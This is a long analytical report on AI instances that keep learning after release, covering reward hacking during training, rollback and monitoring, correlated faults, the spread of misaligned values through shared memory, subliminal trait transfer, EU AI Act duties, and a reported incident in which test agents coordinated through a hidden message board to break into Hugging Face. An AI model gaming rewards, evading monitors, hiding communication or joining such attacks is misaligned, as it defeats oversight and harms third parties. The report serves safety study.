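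The model learned to earn rewards without doing better work. The company originally discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make faulty calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The company noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether pre-release tests had missed the problem, but the case shows why a provider needs to keep monitoring a model after approving an update.

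A five-hour cycle means about five approvals a day for one shared model, but it would mean 2,400 if 500 companies each had their own. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but Jackson and colleagues note that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches of data. A single lawyer would probably never produce enough feedback for this method.

Overseers have to compare each new version with the reference checkpoint before approving it, because a comparison with the previous version can miss a slow decline. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 99% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each update. After 90 updates it is 90%, and the model has diverged from the reference checkpoint by 0.14 nats. But the 90 divergences between successive versions add up to only about 0.0012 nats, because for small changes, divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change.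 An attacker could exploit this by supplying harmful examples one at a time, whereas today's fine-tuning services can filter a customer's whole dataset at once.

When a provider rejects an update, it also discards the good lessons in it. If 3 out of 1,000 corrections are harmful, the other 997 are lost too. Smaller batches would save more of them but would need more checks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests deciding on each output separately, so that the instance learns from an exchange only after a monitor has approved it. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't reduce capabilities much. Still, an exchange that looks suspicious can contain a useful lesson, and the security tester's assistant would probably lose more useful lessons this way than the lawyer's.

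### Undoing what an instance has learned

Suppose the lawyer's assistant has been learning for 90 days, and on day 60 it learned to send letters without asking her first. The provider can respond in several ways.

| Correction | Effect on the fault | What the lawyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the assistant in every session | Weakens it | Some room in the context window |
| Delete the note responsible | Removes it, unless other notes support it | Anything useful in that note |
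| Roll back to day 59 | Removes it, until the same experience recurs | Everything learned since day 59 |
| Reset to the reference checkpoint | Removes it | All 90 days |
| Retrain on the intended character | Probably weakens it | Parts of the 90 days that are hard to predict |

Reminders are the mildest correction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) had models act out a student's personality in long simulated conversations. All five kinds of reminder it tested slowed the drift away from that personality, but none stopped it. Using a monitor to decide when to repeat a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a schedule. The monitor helped when its measurements determined the reminder's content, so that the reminder addressed the behaviour that had changed.

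Summarising a long conversation, as coding agents often do to make room for more work, is not a dependable substitute for a new session. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that it doesn't reliably reset drift. The paper tested 23 models from 10 organisations. Some began to drift almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Restating the intended role in a prompt helped all of them.

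Deleting a note is simple, but nobody can reliably remove one harmful pattern from the weights, a task Barez compares to brain surgery. If the weights have changed, the provider usually has to choose, in practice, between rolling them back and resetting them.

To roll back, the provider needs saved versions and has to know when the fault began. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the provider can find the day among 90 daily versions in about seven tests by repeatedly halving the interval. If the provider has also kept a log of what the assistant learned from, as Barez proposes, it can go back to day 59 and retrain on the later exchanges without the harmful one, which would save much of the useful learning. The result could still differ from what the lawyer had before, because removing one lesson can change the effect of those that follow. Storage and logs grow with the number of instances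 and the length of their histories.

Retraining on the intended character might keep more of what an instance has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies could require a little character training every day before a model goes back into use. Chan argues that alignment training by reinforcement learning is too large and expensive for companies to do repeatedly. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests that frequent reinforcement learning is affordable for one shared model, although Cursor trains for usefulness in coding, not for character. The number of models is the bigger obstacle. If a daily session took ten minutes on one processor, a million separately trained instances would need nearly 7,000 processors running around the clock.

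Such training also changes the weights that store what the instance learned from its customer. It could make the model overcautious, as DER did, so a security tester might find each morning that her assistant had become wary of her work again. For instances that learn only through notes, one round of training on the shared weights would update every instance but leave its notes in place.

Providers would have less to undo if learning couldn't change the weights that keep a model safe. Barez proposes separating stable components from those that learn, and Chan asks whether a network could keep its core values in a part that never changes. Some research she cites suggests that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer around existing abilities, which would make separation easier. Other work she cites suggests that skills depend on a broad foundation across the network and are hard to isolate.

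### When the provider isn't allowed to look

Most of these methods require information that customers may want to keep private. A law firm's memory store contains facts about its clients, and the firm may forbid the provider to read it, even with software. The provider then can't inspect the memory or use any classifier that reads the firm's traffic. A log of everything an assistant has learned from would be even more sensitive than the memory store.

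Inspecting weights instead of text only partly solves this. Minder and colleagues' method works by recovering the gist of the training data, so a provider that used it on the firm's adapter might learn which industry a secret merger involved. Putterman and colleagues also studied adapters for image generators, each trained on pictures of one celebrity. From the weights alone, their best classifier predicted attributes such as facial hair with 91.3% accuracy. It did far worse at identifying a language model's data sources, so the risk depends on the kind of adapter and what someone wants to find out.

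The provider could send test questions and look only at the answers, but an answer might quote a confidential note. The provider could instead give the firm a program that runs the tests locally and reports whether the instance passed. But it would have to trust the firm to run the program honestly, and anyone with the program could adjust an adapter until it passed.

Local tests can protect individual customers further by adding noise to the results. Suppose each program reports the true result with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. No single report reveals much about the customer who sent it. If a fraction *p* of instances are faulty, the share reporting a fault is

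1/4 + p/2

With a million independent reports, the provider can estimate *p* with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect that 1% of instances have gone wrong. But it doesn't know which ones, so it can only warn every customer or withdraw the update from all of them. Finding and correcting a particular instance requires a customer's permission or at least a truthful report.

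Instances on users' own machines can be invisible to overseers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and lets it learn from daily use doesn't have to report anything, and the developer can't block an update or restore an earlier version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that open-source agents with unbounded updates will appear once continual learning is widespread, and that competition from them could push companies to offer similar agents. A company might instead keep such agents internal and regularly release tested, fixed snapshots. This would leave far fewer versions to oversee, but customers would lose the private learning that made their instances different.

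## Are differing instances safer as a group than identical copies?

A provider that serves one frozen model to a million customers has only one system to check, but any fault in it reaches all of them. If the instances learn separately, the provider has far more to check, but a fault that one instance picks up may stay in that instance. Which population is safer depends on how many instances have to go wrong to cause serious harm, and on how much the instances still have in common after learning separately.

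### Aligned together or misaligned together

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what people intend it to. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the advanced systems in use at any one time will probably all be about equally aligned, because they will be so similar. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer will make many copies, and most other organisations will buy or license one. A rival that trains its own will copy the method that worked, since a failed attempt would be very expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to build later ones, and this would tend to pass on whatever alignment the existing ones have.

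Hubinger thought this similarity would make conflict between AIs less likely, but also that misaligned systems with similar designs or the same weights could easily coordinate. They could all behave well until they were able to act together, so people might never see one of them act too early and fail. It would then matter a great deal whether the first advanced system was aligned.

One commenter replied that systems would probably share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, and that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Another expected similar training methods to produce dissimilar models, and thought that fine-tuning could produce "more-or-less a different model". Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change what it is trying to achieve.

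For today's models, the evidence since then favours the commenters. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmless data, and the copies ended up differing widely in safety. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code, and it became hostile. But Hubinger had in mind much more capable systems with settled goals of their own, which these experiments didn't test.

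Commenters also doubted that similar systems would find it easy to cooperate. They argued that people are built very much alike and still fail to reach agreements, and that even identical systems can conflict if each prefers outcomes that benefit its own user. Hubinger accepted that AIs would have such preferences, but expected them to be much more alike than people are. An Anthropic experiment described in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the doubts were reasonable. The company put Claude agents into one shared codebase with instructions to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Since a difference of one instruction was enough to set closely related agents against each other, months of work for different customers could also do so.

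### One fault everywhere, or a few faults in different places

Suppose the reference checkpoint has a serious hidden fault with probability a = 0.01, and every instance inherits it. Suppose also that each of N = 1,000 instances independently acquires a serious fault of its own with probability b = 0.001. The probability that at least one instance is faulty is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)^N = 1 − 0.99 × 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.64

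For 1,000 identical frozen copies, the probability that at least one is faulty is 1%. The probability that all 1,000 are faulty is about 1% whether the instances are identical or learn separately, because the chance that every instance acquires its own fault is negligible. Separate learning makes it much more likely that at least one instance is faulty, but it raises the average number of faulty instances only from 10 to about 11.

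If one faulty instance can do grave damage alone, for example by helping someone build a weapon, the varied population is much more dangerous than the identical one. If the damage requires hundreds of instances to act together, the two populations are about equally dangerous, because only the inherited fault affects that many.

Variety reduces the risk from the inherited fault only if later learning happens to repair it. Suppose the checkpoint was faulty and each of 1,000 instances has an independent 10% chance of losing the fault as it learns. At least one instance will almost certainly lose the fault, but about 900 will still have it.

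The result changes if instances acquire faults together. In the last two rows of the table, each instance still has a 0.1% chance of acquiring a fault, but instances share what they learn, so they acquire it at the same time.

| How instances acquire faults | At least one faulty | At least 100 faulty | All faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't (identical frozen copies) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Each on its own | 64% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
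| In ten groups of 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| All at once | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The average number of faulty instances is about 11 in each of the last three rows. Sharing doesn't change that average, but it makes failures rarer and larger. Dividing the instances into ten groups doubles the chance that at least 100 are faulty, compared with letting each learn on its own.

Real instances may acquire the same fault even if they share nothing after release, because the same weights tend to respond to similar experience in similar ways. Liang and colleagues' agents, for example, nearly always recorded a broader permission than the user had given. If a thousand customers each waive confirmation once, hundreds of their assistants could therefore end up skipping it too often. For such faults, the second row of the table understates the risk of large failures.

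Isolated faults have one advantage for overseers. If one instance in a thousand misbehaves, the provider can compare its history with those of sound instances to see what differs. The provider can't do this when every instance has inherited the fault, and the behaviour may then look normal.

### Second opinions from similar models

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The usual objection compares it to a field of identical crops, which a single disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without any such disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order and taking the highest remaining applicant on their list. Each firm can draw up its own list or use a more accurate one available to both. Under fairly general conditions,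 each firm gains by using the shared list whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if both kept their own.

Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three applicants, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's own list is correct half the time and in random order otherwise, so it puts the good applicant first 67% of the time. A shared list that is correct 65% of the time and random otherwise puts her first 77% of the time. But one of the firms hires her 88% of the time if both use the shared list, and 92% of the time if each uses its own. This is because both firms miss her when the shared list puts her last, while with separate lists the second firm can still hire her if the first doesn't.

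Bommasani and colleagues (2022) were concerned that if every employer uses the same algorithm, it may reject the same applicants everywhere, an effect they call outcome homogenisation. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion, and they warn against relying on the comparison with crops. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in the hiring market it models, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The harm from sharing an algorithm varies from one setting to another. It is likely to be high when an overseer relies on one instance to catch another's mistakes, because that works only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

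Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the errors of *n* forecasters have the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average forecast is

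σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. With ρ = 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered an exam question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions but was often outvoted.

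These studies compare different models, not separately adapted instances of one. In the nearest case, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two related Llama models, one of which also handles images. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on their errors even more often, so a shared base isn't the only possible cause. The paper also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. A customer's notes or adapter would change some of an instance's answers, but probably not most of the mistakes it inherited from the base model.

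### How instances become alike again

Instances that have diverged can also become more alike again. An operator can copy useful notes from one memory store to others, combine the weight changes from many instances, or train one instance on text that another wrote. Confidentiality limits such sharing between companies, but a company that runs a thousand of its own agents has good reason to allow it among them.

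How far a fault spreads depends on how the operator shares what the instances learn. Suppose one of 1,000 instances has learned a harmful habit through changes to its weights. If the operator averages all the weight changes, each instance receives only a thousandth of the harmful change, which will probably have no visible effect. But if the instance has written a harmful note and the operator copies it to the other 999, each of them receives the whole note.

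Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, argues that some values also give an AI a reason to spread them. An instance that likes short letters gains nothing if other instances like them too. But the AI in Mallen's example, which dislikes how its developer treats AIs, would benefit from other instances' help, so it has a motive to leave them persuasive notes. Mallen thinks this could turn an AI that schemes only in certain situations into one that schemes in all of them.

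His mechanism works only if the notes spread the value to new instances faster than the operator clears the memories of those that hold it. Suppose each instance that holds the value passes it to an average of R others before its memory is cleared. If R is 1.1, one instance leads to about 117 new ones in the fiftieth round. If R is 0.9, the value dies out after reaching about ten instances on average, including the first. The operator therefore only has to stop enough transfers to keep R below 1.

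Mallen's proposed remedies would all lower R. They include giving groups of instances separate memory banks, running some instances without memory, and periodically deleting memories or returning to an earlier checkpoint. The operator could also look for notes that other instances cite unusually often. Since the AI was not consistently misaligned at the start, a fresh copy could help inspect the memories, though it might read a persuasive note and decide not to report it.

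The argument has several weak points. An instance that wants to persuade others may fail, because they may ignore its note or never retrieve it. The mechanism also needs a memory that many instances can read and write, but today's chat products mostly keep each customer's memory separate. Mallen adds that nobody yet knows whether such values would spread through memory banks, shared documents or training during use. If people decide which behaviour to reinforce in that training, an AI has no obvious way to use the training to send messages to later instances.

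Experiments show that ideas can spread between agents once someone has planted them. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers "infected" one agent in a small group with an idea. The idea spread through messages and diverted the group from its task to unrelated goals, some of them harmful. When the idea was misaligned, newly infected agents discussed converting or "purging" the rest. Because the researchers supplied the ideas, the experiment supports Mallen's argument about transmission, but not his suggestion that such values would arise in ordinary use.

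The pattern of contact between agents also matters. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a 1993 game theory result in which players deal only with their neighbours, and an inferior but less risky strategy takes over the whole network very quickly. So limiting each agent to a few contacts may not stop a bad habit from spreading unless the groups of agents are fully separate. According to Anderson, research has so far found the risk from ideas that spread between agents easy to mitigate, but he suggests this may be partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would arise and spread in real groups.

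### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading every shared note would not be enough if instances also learn from each other's ordinary output. In *subliminal learning*, one model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions that trait. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original finding by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if both models had the same base model. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example.

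Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Under suitable conditions, a student that takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output moves its weights partly in the direction of Δ, whatever the output is about. If Δ includes a love of owls, the student picks up some of it. Separately adapted instances of one checkpoint also share a starting point.

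*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identified the direction that a trait adds to a model's internal activity, then tested whether adding that direction made text written under the trait's influence easier to predict. Across ten traits, the added direction helped most reliably when it came from the same model as the text.

A shared starting point strengthens the effect, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't necessary. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted the students whose preference for that animal ended up stronger than every control student's. The last column gives the typical gain among these students, measured as the added probability of naming the animal.

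| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A customer's adapter changes a model much less than retraining it from scratch on the same data in a new order. Two customers' instances are therefore probably closer to the first row than to the second. But the students in the first row were fresh copies, and the study included no students that had learned from customers of their own.

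Dubiński and colleagues also transmitted a harmful trait, a tendency to cheat. They steered a model until it tried to hack the game in every match against a chess program, then had it write number sequences. Student models trained on the sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of matches, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Numbers from unsteered or randomly steered teachers produced no such increase, so training on numbers alone did not cause it. Because the sequences contained only numbers, filtering them for references to chess or cheating would have removed nothing.

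The chess students learned from both the numbers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 leading choices at every step. An operator who trains on saved text wouldn't normally have those probabilities. With ordinary text, Dubiński and colleagues raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, but failed to pass on a harder skill, predicting the output of a small random network. In every experiment, the student remained weaker than the teacher.

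Other researchers consider the effect too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest for adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% without one. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method worked clearly in only one of four models.

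Tang and colleagues found transfer with full training, though in a model with only 160 million parameters, so the claim that the effect requires adapters is too strong. The sensitivity to prompts is less reassuring for a single provider, because its instances often run under the same system prompt. Many customers' instances also learn through adapters, and even Nief and colleagues found the effect in that setting. A provider that trains instances on each other's output should therefore test how they behave afterwards, even if the text looks harmless.

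### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported after a brief independent investigation in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

According to Anderson, the agents had taken over an internal package manager, a tool for distributing software, and used filenames in it as a hidden message board. They shared ways to break into systems, which probably let some of them continue where they would otherwise have failed. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were. OpenAI cleared the board once without realizing what it was, and the agents set it up again. As of August, there was no evidence that any agent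 had tried to report or stop the others.

The incident supports Hubinger's expectation that similar systems can coordinate easily. It also shows that agents can go wrong together without a hidden long-term plan. These agents faced similar tasks, and many responded in the same unwanted way. Anderson concludes that developers underestimate the risk of such sudden, correlated failures. But unlike the systems in Hubinger's scenario, these agents didn't wait until nobody could stop them, and about 500 never joined.

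The incident is weaker evidence for Mallen's argument. Anderson thinks ambitious goals should spread more readily, because an agent that can't achieve its goal alone has more reason to recruit others. But this group kept to a modest goal. Anderson says the agents wanted the answers to their test, while METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Anderson adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged these agents more than they changed what the agents wanted.

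It isn't clear that shared weights caused the coordination, or even that all the agents had the same weights. Anderson refers to the "LLMs" involved and doesn't say whether there was only one model. The agents communicated through ordinary files, which a model from another company could also have read. OpenAI believes that training its agents as *subagents*, which carry out tasks for a coordinating agent, made them more willing to defer to others. Another developer's agents with similar training might also have joined in. Only a comparison with a mixed group on the same task could separate these explanations.

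The incident is even weaker evidence about instances with months of separate experience. The lawyer's and the security tester's assistants might respond differently to a message urging them to join an attack, but both might also have inherited a readiness to follow their peers. The participation rate doesn't apply to commercial products either, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and weakened the models' refusals of cybersecurity requests.

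Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. Mallen suggests a copy of the same model without access to the agents' memories. A copy without memory avoids the faults the agents acquired, but it keeps every fault in the reference checkpoint and may have too little information about the work to recognise a bad action. A model from another family might also avoid the checkpoint's faults, though the studies of correlated errors suggest it would still make many of the same errors as the agents.

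## What do the rules require of a system that learns after release?

Providers have so far largely decided for themselves how closely to watch their customers' instances. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will limit that freedom for some products. A few of its provisions deal specifically with systems that keep learning.

The Act distinguishes *AI systems*, the products people use, from *general-purpose AI models*, such as the language models inside them. A system is *high-risk* if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or serves a listed purpose in an area like recruitment, education or law enforcement. Before a high-risk system is released, its *provider*, usually the company that puts it on the market, must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets requirements including those for risk management, documentation,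 human oversight and accuracy.

A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, however much it learns. An assistant that drafts a lawyer's letters probably isn't high-risk, but it would be if her firm set it up to rank job applicants.

### When learning produces a new system

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose it was assessed for.

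Unplanned continual learning would constantly meet these conditions. Article 43(4), quoted in full on myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, therefore has a rule for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that retrains every month on each customer's decisions. The company could promise in its documentation that every copy will miss at most 10% of suitable applicants, and that this rate will differ by no more than 3 percentage points between men and women. A copy whose miss rate rises from 7% to 9% is still within the documented limit, but one that reaches 14% has exceeded it and may need a new assessment. Article 43(4) doesn't seem to require all copies to change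 in the same way, but it doesn't mention separately adapted copies either.

Such a promise is harder to check than to write. If 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women have applied to a customer, and the tool misses about 10% of each group, the measured difference between the two miss rates has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points, which is larger than the permitted difference. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would require about 1,800 suitable applicants of each sex. The vendor would instead have to run every copy on a large shared set of test applications, which brings back the burden of testing many instances.

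A provider also has a reason to promise as little as it can. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that the scope of the initial assessment is a strategic choice because it determines who must reassess the system later. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank that received input from members including Apple and Microsoft. In his reading, learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a vague statement that the tool will "improve with use" shouldn't be enough.

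The Act leaves some doubt about how certain an effect on compliance must be for a change to count as substantial. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a change that "may affect" compliance. A provider that doesn't know what a weight update did could ignore it under the article's wording, but perhaps not under the recital's broader wording.

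Both texts cover more than changes to a model's weights. The recital describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could describe an assistant that writes its own notes on how to do its job. Schnurr's proposed list of relevant changes includes new data sources and revised system prompts. A memory store can contain both, so keeping the weights fixed would not by itself exempt a hiring assistant from these rules.

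### Cases the definition doesn't settle

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance data, and also has it analyse videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover them.

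Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the language model inside the tool with a newer one. Any of these changes could alter how the tool treats different groups of applicants, even if everyone thinks of it as maintenance.

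A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another that hasn't changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery, a second that uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third that uses it to watch for complications. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a declared change control plan. Its estimates improve for elderly patients, but the other two systems now receive numbers from a different distribution than the one their makers tested them on. The third system may get worse at warning of complications, although none of the three has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

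Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests lists of example changes that do and don't count as substantial, like those European regulators already use for software in medical devices. He also notes that under existing EU guidance on product rules, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. That would reduce the testing needed for reassessment, but only if the company can tell which aspects are unaffected. With weight changes it often can't, since training on one subject can alter behaviour in another.

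### Systems that learn from their own results

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains a separate duty for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

To see why, suppose equally suitable men and women apply for jobs in equal numbers, but a slight error leads a hiring tool to fill 60% of its shortlist with men (odds of 1.5 to 1). The employer hires from the shortlist, and the tool retrains on who was hired. If every round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, men make up about 69% of the shortlist in the second round and 88% in the fifth. The vendor could weaken this feedback loop by choosing some applicants for interview at random and giving their results more weight in training.

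This duty fits some of the drift described in earlier sections better than others. The hiring tool's outputs are biased in the ordinary sense. It is less clear that "biased" covers the unjustified refunds issued by Shao and colleagues' service agent, even though the agent's own past outputs shaped what it learned.

### When these duties begin

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The provisions on planned learning, substantial modification and feedback loops therefore don't bind anyone yet.

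The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on sale by then only after their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A recital extends this grace period to later units of the same "type and model". If a vendor sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool in 2029 without a conformity assessment, provided the design stays the same.

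The grace period is straightforward to apply to identical copies, but for copies that learn, it depends on what counts as their design. A vendor could argue that the learning procedure is the design and hasn't changed, whatever each copy has learned. A regulator could answer that a copy that behaves very differently is no longer the same model of product. Even if "significant change" means much the same as substantial modification, the exception for planned learning would be awkward to apply, because a tool from before the deadline may have no initial assessment in which its provider set out the planned learning.

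### A third of the original compute

EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company may become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

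A customer's adapter comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

C ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens processed)

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for that model is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a law firm trains an adapter on 1,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, it processes 3 million tokens and uses at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is roughly 1.7 million times higher. If the firm repeated the training every night and the amounts added up, it would reach the threshold in about 4,600 years. A system that only saves notes uses no training computation.

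According to Freshfields, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The compute used to train the firm's adapter is still about 26,000 times smaller than the lower figure.

A threshold based on computation is easy to check and spares small businesses from duties meant for model developers. But even a small adapter can weaken a model's refusals, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether an instance has become less safe and needs a new safety test.

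Accounts of the guidelines differ on whether a modification that uses little compute could ever make the modifier a provider. Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case judgment, with the one-third figure as a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the figure as the specific condition under which a modifier becomes a provider. Under the first account, a regulator could in principle act against a small adapter that gave a model dangerous new abilities, but under the second it would need another rule to do so.

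The threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that any further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer that retrained its model every night for every customer would still legally have one model. The developer remains responsible for the model as it changes, but its updates never require assessment as a new model, regardless of their number or size.

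### Who is responsible for what

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) summarises the usual division of duties. The model's developer keeps the duties that concern the model, and the company that builds a product on it takes on those that concern the system. The table applies this division to several adapted instances.

| What happens | Responsible for the model | Responsible for the system |
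|---|---|---|
| An assistant saves notes about a lawyer | Original developer | Supplier of the assistant |
| A firm trains a small adapter for drafting | Original developer | Supplier of the assistant |
| A firm turns the assistant into a tool for ranking applicants | Original developer | The firm, as provider of a high-risk system |
| A hiring tool learns within its assessed limits | Original developer | Vendor of the tool |
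| A customer substantially modifies the hiring tool | Original developer | The customer |
| A company retrains a model with over a third of its original compute | That company, for its modification | Supplier of the system |

In the last row, the company has to document only its own changes and data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But if the model carries systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for such models.

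When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the Omnibus requires the original provider to give the customer sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The original provider can be fined if it doesn't. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so suppliers of general assistants have an obvious reason to put that in their terms.

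The table assumes that someone decided to make the change. Schnurr finds it unclear whether an employer has created a high-risk system when its staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still rank them by hand. An agent that acts on its own is a harder case, because it could take on such work without being told to. For example, an assistant with memory might gradually learn that a manager likes to see the best candidates first. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

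### Versions, documents and incidents

The AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release and requires providers to plan for that learning. This makes it better prepared, at least for those systems, than Barez suggests in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He claims that current frameworks, including the Act, implicitly assume that development ends at deployment, and he expects versioning, documentation and the attribution of incidents to break down when development continues.

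Barez asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions, or ten million, and finds no natural boundary. Under the Act, a high-risk system becomes a new system when an unplanned change affects its compliance or purpose, however many interactions that takes. This answers his question in principle, but in practice somebody still has to notice that a particular copy has changed in this way, and they can't do that by counting interactions.

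Barez is right that a description of a learning system at one moment goes out of date. Article 43(4) deals with this by having the provider document a range of future behaviour. But that range is only as accurate as the provider's forecast, and nobody has yet shown that they can forecast how copies of a general assistant will change over months of separate learning. The provider must also run *post-market monitoring*, collecting and reviewing experience from use to see whether the system needs correction. The Commission is due to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

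The bodies that carry out outside assessments may also lack the right expertise. The Omnibus lists types of AI for which they can seek approval. One entry covers systems "that learn from their environment", but it belongs to a category that excludes generative AI. A language-model assistant that learns would instead come under the entry for generative systems or the one for emerging technologies such as agents, and neither mentions learning.

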